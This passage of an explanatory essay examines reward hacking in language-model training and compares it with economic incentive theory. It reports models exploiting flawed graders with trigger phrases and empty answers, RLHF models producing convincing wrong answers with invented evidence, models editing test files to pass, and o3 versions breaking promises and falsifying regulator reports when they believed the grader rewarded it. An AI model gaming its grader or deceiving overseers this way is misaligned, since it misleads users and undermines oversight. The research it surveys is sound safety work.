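| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over instead of answering.

A rare trigger may fail to spread because the model's ordinary answers are improving at the same time. Using the trigger increases the model's reward only while answers containing it pass more often than ordinary ones. This would also explain what happened when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" error less reliable. When the word worked 80 percent of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 updates. When it worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it.

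### Why the error rate before training is a poor guide

At the start, the grader with the "reason step by" flaw would have accepted only about 13 percent of wrong answers. Its Youden's index was therefore about 0.87, and if its errors had been random, training would have gone nearly as well as with a perfect grader. A grader that accepted 50 percent of wrong answers at random had a much lower index, but OLMo still reached 87.4 percent with it. But a systematic error rate, unlike a random one, changes during training as the model changes its answers. Once nearly every answer contains the phrase, the grader accepts nearly every wrong answer.

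The same thing happened with the graders that accepted near misses. Getting close to the right number is much easier than getting every digit right, and by about update 50 the false-positive rate had risen to nearly 1. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and progress stalled.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of near misses by having the grader accept errors on only one side of the right number. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Suppose the right answer is 100. If the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model unsure of the exact answer does best to aim for 100. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, the model does better to aim for about 105, a wrong answer.

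The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect. But rewarding near misses, which had caused only a plateau in the two main models, made this one collapse at most of the tolerances tested. It could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding closeness taught it little.

Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers mostly reject correct answers, while language models used as graders mostly accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. In one training run they describe, 94 percent of the outputs came to consist only of "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted.

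But many false positives are hard to exploit. In another study in the survey, incomplete test suites for Python problems inflated the training score but didn't reduce accuracy on separate problems. Wrongly accepted programs also didn't become more common over 800 updates.

A better audit can give some warning that a model is exploiting its grader's errors. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and software could work out exactly which ones mattered. One flawed grader checked only whether the features in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. Extra features never lowered the score, so the model padded its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three mattered.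 The grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact grader raised the true score to 0.871.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited each grader, measuring how often it preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the type of failure but not its size. However, the audit included padded explanations, and an auditor who hadn't thought of padding might have missed the problem.

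### Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model scores each output instead of accepting or rejecting it, but it can still overrate certain features. When it does, training on its scores tends to improve true quality at first and reduce it later, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying people for thousands of judgements. A large reward model played the part of the human judges, and its choices trained smaller reward models, which then graded a language model. The large model's score served as the measure of true quality. In reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

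true score = d × (α − β × log d).

Here d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the outputs of the trained and original models. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the starting score is set to zero. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. It falls back to zero when d is 7.4, and further training makes the model worse than it was at the start. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising for much of this decline, so a developer watching only that score would not see the true score falling.

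Larger reward models had a lower β. In the example, reducing β to 0.4 would raise the peak to 1.79 and move it to d = 4.5. Training the smaller reward models on more of the large model's choices also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 choices did little better than chance.

Independent, bell-curve noise can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's score were true quality plus such noise, the expected true score would rise by a fixed fraction of each increase in the reward model's score. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, the same ratio as the updating weight in Holmström's model. The noise would make the true improvement smaller than it appeared but wouldn't reverse it. So either the noise was unusual or the errors followed a pattern that training could exploit.

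The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a model directly on human preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### Have newer reward models fixed this?

Newer reward models still have biases that training could exploit. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. All five preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer included such a phrase, their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average.

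Attempts to fix one bias can create another. Older reward models often favoured long answers, so developers trained newer ones on data chosen to remove that preference. Several of these penalise length so much that they sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and answer order by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to each bias and removing it, without significantly reducing accuracy on the benchmark. The method worked less well on biases towards agreement with the user and towards the writing style of particular models.

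A reward model that does better on a fixed test may still be worse for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak score from a larger judge.

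In one comparison between judges with 4 billion parameters, the model trained by the immediate judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by update 460. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the model they trained.

This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The larger judge that supplied the final ratings also answered immediately, so it may have shared preferences with the smaller judges that did the same. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Gupta and Joshi describe a separate study in which models exploited non-reasoning judges of every size, while models trained by reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them.

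### Did training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

A model that exploits a reward model trained on people's judgements might fool people too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. For the questions, the reward models had learned from human judgements. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

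Training barely improved correctness, but human evaluators approved more outputs. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent. The trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for its wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

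Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, which left the model little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models received no passages, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

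Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they took the passages away again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The original hacking must therefore have depended partly on the older model or the way it answered, although they attribute it entirely to the missing information.

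They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun the training. Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands, but it is weak evidence about training in which the model has the information it needs. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that missing information matters because a shortcut spreads more easily when ordinary attempts rarely succeed.

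### How well do the remedies work?

Developers can update a reward model by collecting new judgements on the trained model's current outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this, again with a larger reward model in place of people. After one round, continued training eventually pushed the true score below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive at the same distance from the starting model. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on the judgements from every round worked better than using only the latest ones.

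Restarting the language model from its original version each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last version, the model over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, even with updated reward models. Their language model had only 410 million parameters, so these effects may not be the same size in much larger models.

Combining graders has helped less. Averaging the reward models from all four rounds did no better than using the latest one, although combinations improved when the reward models were larger. One possible reason is that graders often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading language models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two, so a phrase that fools one may well fool most of the others.

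A developer can also retrain a grader on the tricks that fool it. In one study in the survey, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had caused. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained graders between 9 and 31 percent of the time. Only seven studies in the survey tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

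Using a correct grader some of the time can also help, if one is available. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one for one update in ten, progress that had previously plateaued was only delayed. They needed a correct grader at every second update to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed grader then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the updates with the correct one.

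Limiting how far a model can drift from its starting point prevents some of the damage, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for drifting worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

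## Where does the comparison between an evaluator's inference and a reward signal break down?

A mayor who borrows heavily to raise growth before a party congress improves the figure his superiors look at without doing much for the city. Similarly, a model that adds "Certainly" to its answers raises its score without making the answers much better. Economists have studied problems like the mayor's for decades, and some researchers think the results also apply to models.

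Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because that would require foreseeing every circumstance, describing it exactly and proving afterwards what happened. Designers of reward functions face much the same limits. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The paper concludes that designers will routinely get rewards wrong, so they should look for the best incomplete arrangement, as economists do.

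Human contracts are incomplete too, but other rules fill the gaps. A mover paid for each box he carries across a room will walk around a vase in his path, even though his contract doesn't mention vases, because he expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed if he breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this view to language models and describes its implications for them as underexplored.

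*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) looks at systems in which one model delegates parts of a task to others. The supervising model is what economists call the principal, and it can't see everything a subordinate model has read or how the subordinate reached its answer. The paper illustrates the problem with a goldmine that yields a find worth either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage shirks, but a $100 bonus for the larger find makes him work and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

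In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson disputed a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which people gradually lose control to AI systems. Hanson read it as a claim that AI agents would extract enormous gains from their principals, and he thought the research on agency problems did not support gains that large. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, consulted several economists and concluded that the research provides little evidence either way. Small changes in the assumptions of its models can reverse their conclusions. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

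Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) raises a more basic objection. A bonus works because the miner knows about it and wants the money, but Turner argues that a model in training need not want its reward or even represent it. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the model.

The owner fixes the miner's bonus in advance, while the manager in Holmström's model of career concerns works to influence what employers will conclude about him. A reward could therefore resemble a contract without resembling an evaluator's inference.

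### Judging the agent or judging the output

In Holmström's model, employers care about this year's result because it helps them judge the manager's ability. A grader scores an answer without judging the model that wrote it, so the incentive doesn't depend on uncertainty about the model's ability. A grader can score a model's millionth answer exactly as it scored the first. The signal in GRPO does fade as a model improves, but only because the answers in a group stop differing in score.

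Dewatripont and colleagues show the difference in a single formula. Under career concerns, the marginal incentive is the covariance of ability with the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result points to effort. Under a contract, the formula becomes

marginal cost of effort = covariance of the utility of pay with the likelihood ratio.

A reward signal doesn't have to reveal ability, so an employer could write a good contract based on a record of a mayor's hours even if the record reveals nothing about how able he is.

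The comparison breaks down in the cases where a less informed evaluator got more effort. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's incumbent stopped working when voters could see his effort, because it no longer affected their view of his ability. A grader that could see whether a program really sorts any list would just be a better grader. A student studied when employers saw only a pass or fail, but Dewatripont and colleagues note that under a contract, blurring the measure of performance raises the cost of getting effort. What made the student study more is no reason to expect a model to learn more from a vaguer grader.

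### Expected effort and the group average

Employers subtract the effort they expect from a manager's results before they judge the manager. A fixed reward function doesn't adjust for expectations, so a correct answer earns 1 point no matter how often the model has been correct before.

GRPO subtracts the group average, which looks closer to what employers do. When two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When six are correct, the figures are +0.58 and −1.73. As correct answers become more common, each one gets a smaller advantage and each wrong answer gets a larger penalty, much like Holmström's rat race.

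But employers have to guess the manager's effort, and their guess can affect his incentive. In Gan and Li's example, a worker shirked because employers expected him to shirk and therefore learned nothing from his results. The group average, by contrast, is measured from the same answers it helps to judge, and it moves with the model automatically. In both groups of eight, a correct answer is 2.31 above a wrong one, and subtracting a different number would leave that gap unchanged. A model can still get stuck if it hardly ever writes a correct answer, but low expectations can't be the cause.

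Subtracting the average mainly makes the updates steadier. Suppose a grader gave 10 points for a wrong answer and 11 for a correct one. Without the subtraction, an update would make every sampled answer more likely, and correct answers would gain on wrong ones only because their increases were slightly larger. This would work on average, but any single update would depend mostly on chance. With the subtraction, a small group still gives an imprecise average. Gupta and Joshi cite work showing that the comparison with the group understates advantages on hard prompts and overstates them on easy ones.

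### Does noise weaken a reward?

In Holmström's two-period model, employers discount noisy results, and the discount is what weakens the manager's incentive.

Suppose a grader gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, then adds independent random noise to each score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers still score 1 point more on average. If the training procedure uses these scores directly, the average update is the same as it would be without the noise, because the procedure doesn't infer anything from the scores and so doesn't discount them for being noisy.

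The noise makes each update less reliable. With four correct and four wrong answers, the wrong ones will have the higher average score about 24 percent of the time. With 400 of each, this will practically never happen. A developer can therefore recover much of the lost reliability by using more samples.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, brings back a kind of discount. If half the answers in a large group are correct, luck raises the standard deviation of the scores from 0.5 to about 2.06. This shrinks the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers from 2 to 0.49, or 24 percent of its original size. Real differences account for only 6 percent of the variance in these scores, and 24 percent is the square root of that share. Employers in Holmström's model would scale by the 6 percent itself, so they would discount more heavily.

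GRPO's discount is closer to the one a politician faces when voters can only keep or dismiss him, since his incentive also shrank in proportion to the standard deviation of results. A developer can offset the discount by making each update larger, although this also enlarges the noise, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* shows that its correction for flipped scores recovers the right average update exactly under Dr. GRPO, but only approximately under ordinary GRPO unless the developer knows the right scaling.

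Not all grading errors average out like this. If a grader reverses 20 percent of its pass/fail verdicts, the errors lower the average score of correct answers and raise that of wrong ones. The gap between the two averages falls from 1 to 0.6, which is the grader's J, and taking more samples will not restore it.

A reward model can also make the same error every time it scores a particular answer. If it always overrates that answer, writing the answer again won't expose the mistake, and training will favour overrated answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's calculation for reward models concerned errors of this kind, which is why the ratio from Holmström's model appears in it.

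### What does effort cost a model?

Holmström's manager dislikes effort and weighs that against its benefits, so a weaker incentive reduces effort for as long as it lasts. Training a model only on pass or fail adds no penalty for the effort of being correct, so if the errors are random, a weak signal can eventually produce the same behavior as a strong one.

That changes if developers penalize length. Suppose that checking its work raises a model's chance of a correct answer from 70 to 90 percent but makes the answer 1,000 words longer, and that the developers subtract 0.1 from the score for every 1,000 words. With a perfect grader, checking adds 0.2 to the average score before the 0.1 penalty, so training encourages it. With a grader whose J is 0.3, checking adds only 0.06 before the same penalty, so training discourages it, and longer training does so more thoroughly. When effort carries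 a penalty, noise can reduce it permanently, as it does for the manager.

Developers can impose such a penalty without meaning to. If they treat an answer that runs past the length limit as a failure, a model with sound but long reasoning loses the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that this acts like noise in the grading. Leaving the unfinished answers out of the update helped when the limit was short, but not when it was long.

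A penalty for moving away from the starting model works more like the manager's cost of effort. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the standard formula for the model that best balances reward against this penalty:

final probability of an output ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β).

Here β is the weight on the penalty, and ∝ means "in proportion to". If β is 0.5 and two answers start out equally likely, the model learns to give the better one 88 percent of the time when their rewards differ by 1, and 73 percent of the time when they differ by 0.5. The logarithm of the odds changes in proportion to the reward gap, much as the manager's effort equaled the updating weight.

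However, the penalty applies to any change in the model's behavior, whether it increases or reduces effort. A model that already checked every answer before training would be penalized for dropping the habit, whereas slacking off takes a manager no effort.

### Does a model work for its reward?

A manager can respond to a reward he has never received. He works this year because he expects employers to look at his results next year, and if a new superior announces that growth no longer matters, he can change his plans right away. Training, by contrast, changes a model only after the model has written something and a grader has scored it.

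Career concerns also rely on penalties that are never imposed. In Holmström's model, the manager works the expected amount because slacking would make him look untalented, so nobody sees him slack. A training procedure can't discourage lazy answers that the model never writes. Once all the answers in a group earn the same score, the model may keep its good habits, but the prospect of a lower score doesn't maintain them.

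Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to the action, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Many people expect such a robot to end up wanting the button pressed, but Turner asks why that would be more likely than the robot wanting blue walls if the room were blue. Selecting robots that earn high reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with the reward, including clean rooms. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main goal.

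He allows some exceptions. Training could strengthen the habit of thinking about reward in a model that already made decisions that way, and he expects intelligent systems trained this way to care about reward to some extent. He limits the argument to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, such as PPO, the predecessor of GRPO. He says he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. This is a large gap, because a language model's training text has usually included a good deal about rewards before anyone uses rewards to train it.

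For many purposes, the economic comparison holds despite Turner's objection. If training makes higher-scoring outputs more common, the model will behave on similar prompts much as if it were seeking a high score, whatever produces the behaviour. The difference between the model and a worker shows when two features that always occurred together in training later appear separately. If the goal in training was always the only red object, the rewards can't determine whether the model will later go to the goal or to something red, whereas a worker who knew he was paid for reaching the goal would go there.

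Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a related difficulty with their own comparison. An employee has wishes of his own, and the employer has to compensate him for setting them aside. An AI system's designers supply its goal, so in principle it needs no such compensation. They argue that a conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from what the designers want, because a system that earns a high reward may serve the designers badly.

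### Finding whatever the grader overrates

In the simplest economic models, effort is a single quantity that the agent can raise or lower, but a language model can produce any text, including text the grader's designers did not anticipate. Carlier and Davidson think existing theory helps least here, because most of its models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do.

A few models drop that assumption. In one, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of later profits. It follows almost immediately that the worker does so and the employer suffers. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such models can teach much about AI, since the hard question is which harmful actions the designers have overlooked. A reader replied that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow quickly from the assumptions and are still useful.

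Graders contain flaws that models find without help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training on mathematics problems with a language model as judge collapsed in five of ten runs. In most of the collapsed runs, the model learned to submit empty answers because the judge sometimes accepted them, and the habit was fixed within about 170 updates. In another study, models had to work out a logical rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. One model listed the labels without finding a rule on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks.

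The search is limited because training can only strengthen outputs that the model sometimes writes. People also search, as Chinese city leaders did when they turned to debt and land deals. The simple model of effort leaves out searching by both people and machines.

A 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom fits better. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain it, an agent divides his effort among several tasks, and the principal can measure some of them better than others. Rewarding the tasks that are easier to measure draws effort away from the rest. Holmström and Milgrom's example is a teacher who can prepare pupils for a standardised test or teach them to solve problems creatively. A bonus for test scores may draw so much effort away from teaching creative problem-solving that a fixed salary is better.

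Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's value to the school is √(hours on the test × hours on problem-solving). On a fixed salary, she works 10 hours and splits them equally, for a value of 5. With a large bonus, she works 12 hours but spends 10 of them on the test, so the value falls to about 4.5 despite the extra work. With a small bonus, she might work 11 hours and split them 6 to 5, for a value of about 5.5.

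Reward hacking follows the same pattern, with passing the test suite as the measured task and writing a program that works in general as the unmeasured one. The teacher's tasks compete for her limited hours, whereas a model's outputs compete because their probabilities must add up to 1. An answer that exploits the grader can therefore become more common only if other answers become rarer.

Economists advise weakening the reward for what is easy to measure, and sometimes removing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, for example, that a self-driving car might need a smaller reward for speed so that a much less reliable reward for considerate driving can have an effect. Stopping training early serves a similar purpose. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a moderate amount of training on the flawed reward worked best, just as the small bonus worked best for the teacher.

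In the multitask model, the principal still knows what the neglected task is. The school knows that creative problem-solving matters but can't measure it. But a developer may not learn that there was a second task until the model in training starts submitting empty answers.

### Where the likeness returns

A grader that scores outputs directly doesn't infer anything, but a reward model has to learn from people's comparisons, some of which are wrong. Noise in this evidence can weaken the reward much as luck weakens a career incentive.

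Suppose people who judged carefully would prefer answer A to answer B 90 percent of the time, and that someone then flips 20 percent of the labels at random. A now wins in

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of the comparisons. In the common design, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. With correct labels that difference is log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. With the flipped labels it is log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, so even a reward model with unlimited data would learn less than half the true gap.

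The table repeats the calculation for other preferences. These figures are derived from the formulas and are not experimental results.

| True preference for A | Preference after 20% flips | Score gap, correct labels | Score gap, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

If developers train a language model on these scores with a penalty for drift, the smaller gap changes the model less. With a β of 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the model would choose A over B 90 percent of the time when the labels are correct and 74 percent when some are flipped. The result resembles Holmström's because the noise lowers the reward for a better answer and the penalty counts against that reward.

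Employers shrink every surprise by the same proportion, but flipped labels shrink strong preferences the most, because no preference can appear stronger than 80 percent when 20 percent of labels are flipped. Employers also discount results because they know luck affects them, whereas the reward model is trained as if the flipped labels were correct. Learning that results are noisier leads employers to give them less weight, but learning how many labels are wrong lets a developer correct for the errors. If 20 percent are wrong, the developer can calculate that an observed 74 percent means a true 90 percent and restore the full gap.

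Chowdhury and colleagues build such a correction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their bound on the remaining error grows with 1/(1 − 2 × flip rate), which is 1.67 at a flip rate of 20 percent. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, matching the bound for unflipped data would take about 2.8 times as many.

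Experiments mostly agree with the derivation, though few test the size of the gap. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model as the source of correct preferences, corrupted them by known amounts and trained a smaller language model on them with DPO. They measured how often its summaries and replies beat those from before this training. A 10-point increase in noise reduced this win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30 percent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. The model still improved with 45 percent of the labels wrong, but got worse when they were completely random.

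The derivation predicts this shape. For weak preferences, the fraction of the gap that survives is about 1 − 2 × flip rate. Raising the flip rate from 10 to 20 percent therefore removes a quarter of the remaining gap, while raising it from 40 to 50 percent removes all of it. The derivation also fits the finding that a stronger drift penalty generally didn't help, since the penalty and the noise both limit how far training moves the model. But noisier labels also make the learned preferences less precise, which could produce a similar curve.

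Other tests measure only whether the better answer still ranks first, which random label flips below 50 percent shouldn't change if there are enough data. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, flipped up to half the labels when training Llama-3.1-8B to tell apart statements that did or did not express a certain attitude. Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were further apart, and it fell to chance at 50 percent. By their theory, hard-to-separate data need at least 25 times as many examples with 40 percent of labels flipped as with correct labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) likewise reports that reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomised stayed competitive on standard benchmarks. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*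 (2026), the predicted relation between training and reward still held, with a slightly worse fit, when 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels were changed.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) comes closer to testing the gap. It reversed the labels on the 10 percent of real comparisons that looked most likely to be wrong. The reward model then separated preferred from rejected answers in about 5,000 steps instead of 10,000.

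In real data, the flips are unlikely to be uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are wrong, while studies that Im and Li cite put the figure at 25 to 30 percent. The 2026 paper also notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as depending on the pair of answers. If most flips fall on close calls, clear preferences keep more of their gap than the table shows. If people consistently favour the wrong answer for a reason such as its length, the reward model learns that preference too, and the language model can exploit it.

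Results from GRPO suggest that wrong labels affect more than the size of the gaps between rewards. *CleanRM* (2026) trained reward models on a set of safety comparisons, using several methods to correct for wrong labels, and then used those reward models to train language models. One of the methods raised Qwen3-8B's score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 0.665 to 0.727. GRPO's normalisation would have cancelled a correction that only scaled up all the gaps. The corrected reward models must therefore have ranked some answers differently, so the original errors either followed a pattern or were too numerous for the data to average out.

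## Do language models respond to incentives as the theory's agents do?

The agents in economic models know how an evaluator will judge them and choose their effort accordingly. A higher bar for re-election, for example, makes an incumbent work harder only if he expects it. A language model fits this description if it has a belief about how its output will be judged and would behave differently if that belief changed.

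Good behaviour alone can't show whether a language model responds to incentives as the theory's agents do. Suppose a model carefully checks the programs it writes. It may do so because the prompt offers points for correct programs. Or checking may be a habit that earned high scores in training, which the model would keep up even if the prompt offered nothing. Or the model may check so that whoever reads the program will think it able and give it more work later, which would be a career concern. Changing the points in the prompt should affect a model that works for points but not one that acts from habit. Telling the model that nobody will use it again should affect its checking only if it is trying to build a reputation.

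Training could also give a model the more flexible habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flawed test out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

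### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models false beliefs about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

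Simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt can backfire, because models may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the models, using thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trained on the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The measure compares the two copies:

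grader gap = share of programs with comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − share when users want them and the grader doesn't.

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the users' preference over the grader's.

The measure needs two parties who disagree, because a model may otherwise assume that both want the same thing. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues used a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions.

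To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model had. A change in the gap is therefore more informative than its size at any one time.

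They then studied four versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The versions came from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The gaps between those other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. That counts against the explanation that later versions were just better at absorbing documents, which should have widened every gap.

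Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test, this time measuring honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
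| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so that belief didn't make it less honest. The opposite belief made it more honest. It then kept its promise 91 percent of the time, even though the documents had said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap in the early version and a large one in the late version.

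Like the economists' agents, the late version behaved differently when its beliefs about its evaluator changed. But the experiment varied what the grader rewarded, not the size of the reward, so it can't show whether a stronger reward would make the model work harder.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in Redwood's version and 2 in the original.

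### How far does the o3 result reach?

The rise during training was seen in a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. The rise was clear on the short Python problems and the promise test but mixed on two of the other main tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on checkable answers, and didn't find it.

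Olmo's training may not have produced any reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned about this ambiguity, because they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Even then, models that could recall the false facts when asked didn't always use them in a task.

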